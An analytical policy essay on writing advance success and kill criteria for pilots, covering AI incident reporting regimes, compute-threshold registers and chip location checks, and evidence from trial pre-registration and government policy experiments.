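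The state may not need the press, because SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents and gives certain employees of AI developers a way to raise concerns. There will probably be too few of these reports to estimate the total number of incidents. But if officials learned of an incident only from a customer or an employee, and it met the definition, they would know that the developer had failed to report it. They could commit to reviewing the whole arrangement after, say, the third such case.

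SB 53's section on incident reporting contains no target of this kind. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature, lists due dates up to 2038 but no end date. From 2027, the Department of Technology must reconsider the definition of a "frontier model" every year, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and an analysis by the California Legislature adds that the department must assess recent evidence. This is the nearest thing to a review test, but nobody has said what evidence would show that the reports are not worth having.

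That is an odd omission in a law meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that SB 53 lets California gather information about AI's risks before committing to stricter policies, and describes the law as an experiment the federal government could learn from. But Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. His office released next steps on mandatory standards in November, six weeks before the first incident report was due.

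### Europe, the OECD and the White House

The EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities, and reports about the most capable general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement for anyone to combine the two sets of reports or publish them, so the EU might not be able to calculate how complete its reporting is. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Most of the national reports presumably won't come until then.

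The delay leaves time to set criteria, and the reports may be informative. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that would commit companies to analysing an incident's root cause. The Commission could set a minimum share of reports that must identify a cause specific enough for another developer to look for, then check a random sample.

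The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is a template that other organisations can adopt. It is meant to be a global benchmark, which would make incident lists from different countries easier to match. Sidhu and colleagues describe its definitions and questions in some detail but mention no target for how many incidents it should capture. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. This probably improves its coverage, but a rise in entries may partly reflect more eager volunteers.

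The American government has tried both threats and leniency to get AI companies to report incidents. In October 2026, the leaders of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that one of the leaders would build a system for AI developers to alert the government to breaches, hacks and other problems. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that at a meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more incidents.

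Companies have a reason not to disclose incidents. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face hack itself, and LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. Advice to federal agencies does not protect a company from a state's attorney general, so even generous federal leniency might do little to encourage disclosure.

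A year of reduced liability would make a good pilot, but Eastland mentions no measure of success. A rise in reports would be weak evidence of success, because more capable AI agents may also cause more incidents. The task force could instead list the incidents it hears about from victims, security firms and the press, and check how many the developers had already reported. If developers had reported 4 of 20 before the change and 12 of 20 after it, a difference at least this large would have about a 2 per cent probability of arising by chance if the reporting rate had not changed. Agencies could commit to restoring normal liability if the share rose by less than a stated amount. They would also need to check whether incidents became more frequent, since companies that face less liability may take less care.

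None of the five arrangements has a known target for completeness or a stated result that would end it, though some have a feature that comes close.

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Nearest thing to a target or review test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | A yearly review of definitions and evidence |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The deadlines themselves |
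| OECD common framework | Nothing on its own; others can adopt it | An ambition to be the global benchmark |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary reports from anyone | A leaderboard for submissions |
| White House task force | Early warnings from AI developers | A 12-month period of reduced liability, which agencies may extend |

### Searching for missing statements

Outsiders can sometimes test a disclosure duty without help from the people who run it. Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish a statement on how they use AI. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, looked for these statements by running automated Google searches, as a technically skilled member of the public might, and then checking the websites of 198 government bodies. They found 110 statements, including some from bodies that had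 published voluntarily.

The researchers could not find a public list of the agencies that had to comply. After they published their early results, the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, gave them a list of 92 bodies and indicated that all had complied. The researchers had missed 11 of these. Ten were absent from the directory they had started with. The other was the Bureau of Meteorology, whose statement they may have missed because the bureau was moving to a new website.

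The search had found all but one of the roughly 80 listed agencies that the researchers knew to look for. They identified 30 other bodies that might have to publish a statement but apparently had not, and a search this thorough probably didn't miss many statements. The official list included a health agency that closed in 2014 and omitted 23 bodies whose statements the researchers had found.

The main disagreement is about who has to publish. Compliance is 92 out of 92 on the official list, but if the policy also binds all 30 of the other bodies, it is 92 out of 122, or 75 per cent. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of those bodies out of scope, so the true figure is probably in between. The government could have avoided the argument by publishing the list of bound agencies and the compliance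 rate it expected before the deadline. Anyone could then have easily checked whether it met a target of, say, 90 per cent.

This range is still much narrower than in New York, where nobody could count the employers that were required to get an audit. A government can list its own agencies, but it doesn't know which private companies use hiring software.

The researchers also read the statements. In five, they could not tell whether the agency was using AI, and 19 repeated or paraphrased the official standard without giving any real information. An incident registry could also receive many uninformative reports, so its organisers should set a maximum share for these and have someone read a sample to check it.

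*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) did a similar exercise for companies, matching 1,901 AI incidents with the documents that companies file with the American financial regulator. When a filing did not mention the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. They also had to leave out companies that file no such documents, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's parent, Alphabet.

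### Thresholds for training compute

California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in the 2023 US executive order, which has since been revoked. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning as well as original training. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it.

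For a sense of scale, imagine a developer that trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but runs at 40 per cent of that speed on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵

The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but it would not be a frontier model in California.

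The American government came close to collecting such figures regularly. In September 2024, after a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. The proposal stalled because the administration changed, not because a trial had gone badly. A year of quarterly reports could have shown whether officials learned anything new from them.

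### Checking the declared figures

Regulators can't yet verify declarations technically, but they can compare them with outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of the compute used to train many well-known models. One common method, described above, multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Another uses the size of the model and its training data. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

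These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so they are better for raising questions than for proving a violation. If a developer declares 8 × 10²⁴ operations and outsiders estimate 1.1 × 10²⁵, the difference could be error, even though the two figures are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. But an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ would justify asking for the training logs. Before it receives any declarations, a regulator could set how large a gap triggers such a request.

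Outsiders' estimates can also serve as a second list. If outsiders think that 20 models are well above the threshold and the register contains 15 of them, the register is about 75 per cent complete. These lists are not really independent either, because outsiders rely heavily on what developers publish. A model trained secretly for internal use may appear on neither list, so the register will tend to look more complete than it is. Electricity use, chip sales and reports from cloud companies would help, because they don't depend on what developers choose to disclose.

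### Criteria for a compute register

Even a complete and accurate register could measure the wrong thing. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one at California's threshold today would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years.

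A pilot can measure this problem if somebody tests models both above and below the compute threshold. Suppose a government institute tests 30 models and finds that ten can give serious help with a cyberattack. If four of those ten are below the threshold, the register is missing 40 per cent of the models that matter most, even if every developer obeys the law.

The criteria below are for an invented one-year pilot in which about 20 models qualify.

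| Question | Success criterion | Kill criterion | If it meets the kill criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers report? | At least 19 of 20 models that outsiders place well above the line | 15 or fewer | The regulator adds checks through cloud companies and repeats the pilot |
| Are the figures right? | At least 9 of 10 randomly chosen reports are within 20% of the training logs | 6 or fewer | The regulator rewrites the counting rules |
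| Does the line catch risky models? | At most 1 in 10 risky models is below it | More than 3 in 10 | The regulator lowers the line or replaces it |
| Do the reports change decisions? | At least three in the year | None | The regulator closes the register |

Each failure has a different remedy. If developers don't report, the regulator needs better enforcement, because lowering the threshold would only add more models that go unreported. Better enforcement won't help if risky models fall below the threshold. California has a partial version of this third rule, because its Department of Technology may advise lawmakers to redefine which developers the law covers, according to a California Assembly analysis. But California hasn't stated what share of missed models would require the department to do so.

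The last criterion is the easiest to manipulate, because officials can nearly always say that a report "informed" something they were going to do anyway. To prevent this, they could write down what they plan to do about a developer, such as which models to test first, before they open its report. A decision would count only if they changed the plan after reading the report and recorded why. Three changes a year is a low bar, but if officials read 20 reports and change nothing, the reporting probably wasn't worth the effort.

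### Locating the chips

Knowing where advanced chips are would make undeclared training runs easier to find. One proposed method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is.

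Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to verify the location of its chips, and had demonstrated it privately but not yet released it. A demonstration with cooperative customers can show that the software works when nobody is trying to evade it. A useful trial would be harder. The organizers would secretly move some chips to another country and pay a team to disguise their location, for example by having a machine in the permitted country respond in their place.

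The organisers could hide 20 chips in this way, leave another 20 where their owners say they are, and publish two limits beforehand: the minimum number of hidden chips the system must detect, and the maximum number of honest owners it may wrongly accuse. The false-alarm rate would have to be very low for a system that might eventually track millions of chips, because even a rate of 1 per cent would produce 10,000 false accusations for every million correctly reported chips. Twenty correctly reported chips are far too few to show that the rate is below 1 per cent, which would take about 300 without a single false alarm.

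## Does writing the criteria down change what is concluded?

Researchers in medicine and economics have long committed in advance to how they will judge their results, and their experience shows that doing so can change what they conclude. The evidence is stronger for detailed commitments than for brief ones, and many researchers depart from their commitments without telling readers. The most detailed kind is a pre-analysis plan, a dated public document that fixes the outcomes and the analysis before anyone knows the results.

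### One programme, two opposite stories

After the civil war in Sierra Leone, the government and the World Bank piloted a village programme called GoBifo ("Move Forward" in Krio). Each village received $4,667, about $100 per household, for projects such as latrines, school repairs and goat herding. The programme spent roughly as much again on organising and oversight. Its staff set up village development committees and tried to bring women and people under 35 into decisions that older men had dominated. One of the three signatories on each village's bank account had to be a woman. The organisers hoped villages would keep these habits after the money ran out.

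Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (*Reshaping Institutions*, 2012) tested this in 236 villages, half of which they chose at random for the programme. In October 2005, before drawing lots, they agreed with the programme's managers on a short list of effects it might have. They worried that the managers, who were interested in "social capital", might respond to bad results by saying the researchers had studied the wrong aspects of it. In August 2009, while staff were still entering the data from the final survey, the researchers archived a full plan with the exact measures and statistical methods.

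Besides using surveys, the researchers observed how villages behaved. Fieldworkers offered each village a choice between batteries and salt, then stood back and recorded who spoke at the meeting. They handed out vouchers for building materials that were valid only if the village contributed twice their value in its own money. They also gave each village a tarpaulin and returned unannounced five months later to see who was using it.

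The programme improved schools and latrines, and households in participating villages owned more and traded more. It had no detectable lasting effect on how villages made decisions. Across 155 measures of institutions and attitudes, the average effect was 0.028 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.012 to 0.068. About 25 women attended the typical meeting about salt and batteries, and about two of them spoke, whether or not the village had been in the programme. The estimate rules out a gain of more than about one extra woman speaking for every four villages.

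One of the nine hypotheses about institutions looked like a success only until the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Participation in local governance rose, with a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual limit of 0.05. But with 12 hypotheses in all, one could easily look significant by luck, and the correction raised the p-value to about 0.32. The correction was credible because the plan showed how many hypotheses the researchers had set out to test.

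Casey and colleagues then showed what they could have published without a plan. Even if the programme had changed none of the 155 measures, about eight would be expected to differ significantly at the 5 per cent level by chance. They picked from the individual results to write two opposite accounts of the programme. The table gives three of the results behind each account, all significant at that level when taken alone.

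| Result | Villages without the programme | Estimated effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| **"The programme weakened institutions"** | | |
| Villagers voted in the last local election | 85% | 4 points lower |
| Villagers would like to join the development committee | 36% | 4 points lower |
| The village could show researchers its tarpaulin | 84% | 12 points lower |
| **"The programme strengthened institutions"** | | |
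| Someone took minutes at the latest village meeting | 30% | 14 points higher |
| Villagers belong to a women's group | 24% | 6 points higher |
| Villagers agree that responsible young people can be good leaders | 76% | 4 points higher |

Without inventing any numbers, a critic could have explained the first set as "meeting fatigue", and a supporter could have explained the second as democratic habits spreading. An outsider who saw only one half of the table would have had little reason to suspect the other half existed.

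This shows how far selective reporting can go, but not how often it happens. Casey and colleagues built the two stories on purpose, and nobody knows what they would have concluded without a plan. They also departed slightly from the plan. While writing the paper, they added a hypothesis about whether the programme had been carried out properly and sorted the hypotheses into two groups. They disclosed both changes and gave the results with and without the extra hypothesis.

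As the researchers describe it, the plan covered what they would test and report. It had no decision rule for the World Bank, which by one estimate had spent $50 billion on similar programmes over ten years.

### Heart trials before and after registration

In medicine, a much larger change came around 2000, when researchers began registering trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and naming their main outcome there in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials from before and after this change. The trials tested drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, and the same American government institute funded them all. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent).

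Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, they might have published nearly half of the later trials as successes, not far below the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because the researchers had favourable results and did not present them as the main finding.

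There are several other possible reasons for the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin tested some of them:

| Rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared the drug with a good existing treatment, which is harder to beat | About the same share used a placebo: 60% before 2000 and 64% after |
| Drug companies had less influence | Companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials |
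| Researchers had run out of promising drugs | Nearly all the trials tested treatments that regulators had already approved |
| Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new drug to add | Care did improve, and the study can't rule this out |
| The institute took more control of the trials | It was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones, but researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones |

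The earlier trials may also have chosen easier targets, but this explains little of the fall in successes. By a rough sorting of the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can change without preventing heart attacks. Only four of the 25 later trials did. Among trials that counted deaths, strokes or other medical events, successes still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21.

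The main weakness is that researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. Comparing registered with unregistered trials therefore also compares new trials with old ones, and anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the difference. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't call the relationship causal.

Large trials often fail to show a benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That share is well above the one for the later heart trials and well below the one for the earlier ones. Null results can also become more common long after registration is routine. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) examines 35 fertility trials in four leading journals.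 Trials without a significant main result rose from three of five (60 per cent) in 2010–2015 to nine of 12 (75 per cent) in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20 to 83 per cent. The first period has only five trials, so the rise in null results could easily be luck.

Registration probably contributed to the fall in successful heart trials, but the data can't show how much.

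### What editors did about switched outcomes

Researchers who register an outcome can still replace it with another after seeing the results. This is called outcome switching, and a registry lets outsiders catch it. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each report with the outcomes its researchers had named before starting, and when the two didn't match, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

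Goldacre and colleagues used CONSORT, a set of reporting standards that all five journals were listed as endorsing. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes if the report declares the change and gives the reasons, so the team counted declared changes as correct. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87 per cent) needed a correction letter. The reports gave 76 per cent of the main outcomes correctly and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new, more than five per trial.

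| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal* refused to print any letters, but it had the best record on main outcomes, so it wasn't refusing in order to hide the worst reporting. Most of its trials needed a letter because they misreported secondary outcomes or added outcomes without declaring them. The journal reported fewer than half of secondary outcomes correctly. Its editors cited "space constraints", although its reports included an average of nearly three undeclared new outcomes each. They also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre's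 team between one and seven hours per trial.

*JAMA*'s editors replied that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who run the registries. *Annals*' editors wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that they chose poorly. They do, but CONSORT already allows for this, and only 6 per cent of the new outcomes in *Annals* trials were declared as new. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters after an average of 150 days, mostly with replies from the researchers, but its editors never gave their own view. Across the journals, only one of the 58 letters led to a formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in the *BMJ*.

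Goldacre and colleagues took part in these arguments and also reported them, so their account may be biased. However, they published every coding sheet, which let editors and researchers check for mistakes. The team acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in the assessment of one trial. According to Goldacre and colleagues, none of the six was an error, and in one case the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

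The project didn't test whether the switching made treatments look better than they were. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review that found eight studies of that question, in which switching favoured significant results in about half of the trials. Many of the other discrepancies may have been harmless or careless, but a reader who sees only the published article can't distinguish them from changes made to favour a result.

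### Registration without a plan

Researchers who use the American Economic Association's registry give a few basic facts about their experiment and can choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan. About half do. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, could therefore study registration and planning separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised experiments, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of these experiments before they ended, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

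A result is significant at the 5 per cent level if its test statistic, usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, has an absolute value above 1.96. That threshold is a convention, so results just above it should be about as common as results just below. If there are too many just above, either researchers have tried different analyses until one passed the threshold, or they and the journals have held back results that fell short.

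Brodeur and colleagues found a small surplus of results just above the threshold for statistical significance. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this surplus, but it was smaller in experiments with a pre-analysis plan. Articles with registered experiments reported more test results on average (59, against 48 in the others), which may mean that registration makes unwanted results harder to drop.

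Researchers who write detailed plans may already be more careful, and the study can't separate that from the effect of the plan. Brodeur and colleagues point out that requiring plans might therefore achieve less than voluntary plans seem to. Their method also detects only results that narrowly pass the threshold, so it would miss a researcher who replaced a failed outcome with one that passed easily. They wrote the plan for their own study after collecting the test results, and they ask readers to treat the work as exploratory.

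They also cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in the number of results close to the threshold for statistical significance in medical journals after registration became compulsory. This doesn't contradict Kaplan and Irvin, because researchers can switch outcomes without producing a borderline result. But it is another sign that registration alone may do little about some kinds of selective reporting.

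Plans vary a great deal. Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 that researchers, mostly running experiments in economics and political science, had registered between 2011 and 2016. They used the economist Ben Olken's test of whether two programmers who had only the plan and couldn't ask questions would prepare the same data. For the main outcome, 77 per cent of plans passed. About two-thirds gave the exact statistical model, but only a quarter explained how the researchers would handle missing data. Just over half met all four of Ofosu and Posner's basic requirements, which were a clear hypothesis, outcome and treatment, and an exact model.

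Eight per cent of the plans listed more than 50 hypotheses. A plan with that many rules out very little unless the researchers also correct for the number of tests. Of the plans with more than five hypotheses, 29 per cent included a commitment to make this correction.

Ofosu and Posner then compared 93 of the plans with the papers that followed. In 61 per cent of the papers, the authors reported every main hypothesis they had registered. The median paper left out a quarter of its registered hypotheses, main and secondary combined. Eighteen per cent of papers tested new hypotheses, and in most of these the authors didn't tell readers that the hypotheses were new. Authors had changed the statistical model in 14 papers and mentioned the change in only one. Editors or referees had asked for some of these changes, and journal articles have limited space, so not every omission is suspicious.

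Few people check studies against their pre-analysis plans. When Ofosu and Posner surveyed researchers in 2018, only 39 per cent said that a journal's referee had ever mentioned their plan. About a quarter had spent more than a month writing the plan, but eight in ten said that writing one had led them to improve their study. A governance pilot could gain this benefit even if nobody enforced its criteria, because officials who have to name an indicator may discover before the pilot starts that they cannot measure it.

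These plans date from the first six years of the practice, and later ones may be better.

### Do clinical pilots obey their own criteria?

A pilot is supposed to end with a decision rather than the conclusion that usually ends a scientific paper, so the progression criteria of clinical pilots are closer to what a government would write. As the traffic-light results showed, all 14 British trials that clearly missed their criteria in the sample studied by Rosala-Hallas and colleagues carried on anyway. The researchers also had some information about 17 eligible trials that they had to leave out. Thirteen of those had passed and four had their pilots extended, so none had stopped.

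Small separate pilots, which researchers run before applying for funding for a full trial, show a similar pattern. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* reports that many teams intended to go ahead, often after changing the design, although they hadn't strictly met all their criteria. Their papers didn't make clear who had set the criteria or who had judged the results. Avery and colleagues likewise found that researchers running trials with a built-in pilot seldom report in detail how they decided whether to stop, amend or proceed.

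Many pilots have no criteria to follow. In the Rosala-Hallas sample, 21 of the 57 trials had none in the latest version of their protocol. *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials* (2022) found criteria in 48 of 95 outline applications (51 per cent) and 36 of 49 full applications (73 per cent) made to a British public funder between 2017 and 2019. The share may be higher among full applications because applicants added criteria when they had to give more detail, or because the funder preferred applications that already had them.

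None of these studies compares pilots that had written criteria with similar pilots that didn't, so they can't show whether criteria lead to stopping any trials that would otherwise have continued. Criteria did make the decisions easier to examine. Rosala-Hallas and colleagues counted 14 trials that went ahead after missing their targets, which they couldn't have done if those trials hadn't set any.

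### Ministers have no journal editors

Medical researchers began registering their trials in large numbers partly because, in 2005, a group of leading medical journals stopped considering unregistered trials for publication. A minister can extend a pilot without a journal's approval, and there is no registry for the pilot's criteria. The ministry may also control the evaluation and, like NHS England with the Vanguards, never publish an overall report.

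Researchers left out or switched outcomes even when a public registry held the originals and a journal had promised to uphold the standard. Government officials would have more freedom to do the same, and a stronger motive if they had already announced the scheme as a success.

Oostrom (2022), cited by Brodeur and colleagues, found that registration requirements reduced the bias in drug trials towards the company paying for them. A ministry that evaluates its own audit scheme has a similar stake in the result. But drug companies have to satisfy regulators and journals, so the finding may not carry over to a ministry that publishes its criteria voluntarily.

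The Sierra Leone study is a more direct model because its first agreement was with the people running the programme. An outside evaluator and a ministry could sign a list of aims before a pilot starts, and the evaluator could keep the right to publish whatever the results. People would then notice if the ministry later claimed to have had different aims, but the agreement wouldn't force it to close a failed scheme. Ofosu and Posner report that several of the researchers they surveyed had used a plan to protect themselves against partners with rival interests, though most had not.

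Some journals have tried a stronger arrangement called a registered report. Researchers submit their plan before they have any results, and if the editors approve it, they agree in principle to publish the paper whatever the researchers find. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that such papers report more negative results. This resembles a decision rule because the editors commit before they know the results, so they can't favour an exciting finding. A ministry could do the same by having its finance department approve both the money for expansion and a closure date before the pilot begins. The pilot's result would then determine which takes effect.

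Registered reports have had a mixed reception. According to Ofosu and Posner, the editors of *Comparative Political Studies* tried them for a special issue in 2016 and decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Editors at the *Journal of Development Economics* had a better experience, although they and their referees found it hard to judge a study without seeing its results. Officials approving a pilot's thresholds would face the same difficulty.

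A single government pilot with a few criteria is much easier to check, though, than a medical trial with a dozen secondary outcomes. Olken's test would also work well here. Before an AI audit pilot begins, the organisers could give its criteria and a set of invented results to two analysts who had no part in writing them, and ask each whether the scheme should be adopted, revised or closed under the criteria. If the two disagree, the organisers can still rewrite the criteria without anyone suspecting them of trying to save the scheme.

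## Why do governments rarely bind themselves, and when are they right not to?

A minister who has promised that a reform will work has little to gain from a pilot that might show otherwise. Donald Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, called such people "trapped" administrators. They have staked their reputations on a remedy, so they prefer evaluations whose results they can control, which is easier when the objective is vague. Campbell contrasted them with "experimental" administrators, who promise only to keep working on the problem. An experimental administrator might announce that the government will try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing has improved. The administrator could then abandon a failed policy without ending their career.

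A trapped minister for AI would promise that compulsory audits will protect the public, while an experimental one would promise to reduce the number of people who wrongly lose benefits because of faulty software. The experimental minister would start with audits and have another plan ready, such as a human review of every refusal, in case the auditors missed too many faults.

Campbell's main example shows how freely an administrator can choose a comparison when none has been fixed in advance. Connecticut had a record 324 road deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with a severe crackdown on speeding. The next year there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff announced that the state had saved 40 lives. But deaths had risen or fallen by roughly as much or more in each of the four years before the crackdown, and the year after a record is usually better regardless of policy. Campbell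 concluded that the crackdown had done some good, partly because deaths kept falling afterwards, but that at least part of the first year's drop would have happened anyway. If Ribicoff had committed beforehand to a comparison such as the average of the previous five years, he could not have measured his success from the worst year on record. A government that sets up an AI incident registry after an unusually bad year will also be tempted to measure its success from that year.

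In mock advice to trapped administrators, Campbell also wrote that the surest way to get a good evaluation is to collect testimonials from participants. These are most favorable when respondents give their names, answer the agency directly and expect to deal with it again. A regulator that surveys the companies it inspects meets all three conditions.

His remedy works only if voters and journalists reward persistence, and they may not. The Policy Innovation Research Unit's *Policy Pilots and Evaluation* (2013), a record of a British seminar for researchers and civil servants, includes a complaint that commentators treat a change of course as weak leadership instead of learning. Some participants thought small pilots influence decisions more often because they attract less attention. A questionnaire for insurance examiners attracts very little, so its organisers had less to fear from a kill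 criterion than most pilot organisers do.

### Pilots with other jobs to do

Even officials with no reputation at stake may not want a pass mark, because they may not be running the pilot to find out whether the policy works. For *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences* (2015), Ettelt, Mays and Allen interviewed 31 officials, evaluators and local managers about three English pilots in health and social care. They distinguished four purposes of a pilot: to test a policy, to start introducing it, to show other places how to do it well, and to work out the practical details. All three pilots had several of these purposes at once, and in two the purpose changed along the way.

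One of the pilots gave people who needed social care their own budget to spend, instead of services the council chose for them. Thirteen councils took part, and a random draw decided who got a budget first and who had to wait. Less than a year after the programme began, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Council staff then had to prepare for the national scheme while explaining to people in the comparison group why they still could not have a budget. The trial went on, but it could no longer inform the decision it was meant for. The American insurance regulators scheduled their adoption vote before their pilot began, but their decision stayed open until that vote.

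Another pilot tested equipment for monitoring patients at home. It included a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants, while the health department paid for a network that encouraged the NHS to invest in the equipment. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a key reason for such a large trial was to convince professionals who were resisting the technology. Officials with that aim would welcome a success criterion, because it would make a good result more persuasive, but a kill criterion could only undermine their aim.

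Participants in the 2013 seminar described other political uses of pilots. Professional groups may object less to a proposal if the government calls it a pilot. A minister can also announce a pilot to put off an awkward problem, and a decision rule with a date would force the minister to return to it.

Some of this vagueness may be useful. Ettelt and colleagues cite research suggesting that ambiguous goals help people with different aims to work together. A council that wants money for better services and a ministry that wants evidence can both sign up to a pilot if nobody specifies whose aim it serves. But this ambiguity can make the pilot harder to evaluate later. In the third pilot, which funded projects to keep older people out of hospital, officials at first wanted to learn how a wide variety of local projects worked. They then demanded proof of the programme's overall effect, when it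 was too late for the evaluators to select comparison groups.

These three pilots were probably better than average, since the researchers deliberately chose ones with extensive independent evaluations in which the department had confidence.

In the 2003 British review, Jowell recommended that the ministers and officials closest to a policy consider staying out of decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. He wanted departments to let a pilot run its course before extending the policy, and to have a way to abandon the policy if necessary. He also understood why departments resisted. Many British policies begin as manifesto promises, and no minister wants to lose a cherished policy because of research they commissioned. He thought piloting was easier for American states, because one state can try a policy without committing the whole country.

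### What 633 Chinese experiments show

A pilot can mislead even a government that wants to learn from it. China has tested national policies in selected places for decades. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 official documents to reconstruct 633 of these experiments between 1980 and 2020, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance.

The state commission that oversees many of the experiments wanted fairly representative sites, but in 80.7 per cent of the experiments the places that took part were richer on average than those that did not. The difference was statistically significant, at the 10 per cent level, in 50.5 per cent. Sites were more representative when the central government assigned them than when local governments volunteered.

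Local leaders had good reason to volunteer for experiments and then to try hard. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion, but taking part in a failed one was not. During an experiment, local governments spent about 5 per cent more on the relevant policy area, and spending did not rise in the same way in the rest of the country when the policy became national. The experiments therefore tested the policy together with extra money and attention that most of the country did not later receive.

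The central government did not fully correct for this. If an experimental site happened to receive a windfall from land sales, the policy being tested there became more likely to be adopted nationally, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Wang and Yang (2025) report the same main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

About 46 per cent of China's policy experiments never led to a national policy, but the government explicitly cancelled few of them. Most of the failures simply stopped spreading, which makes it hard for anyone else to learn from them.

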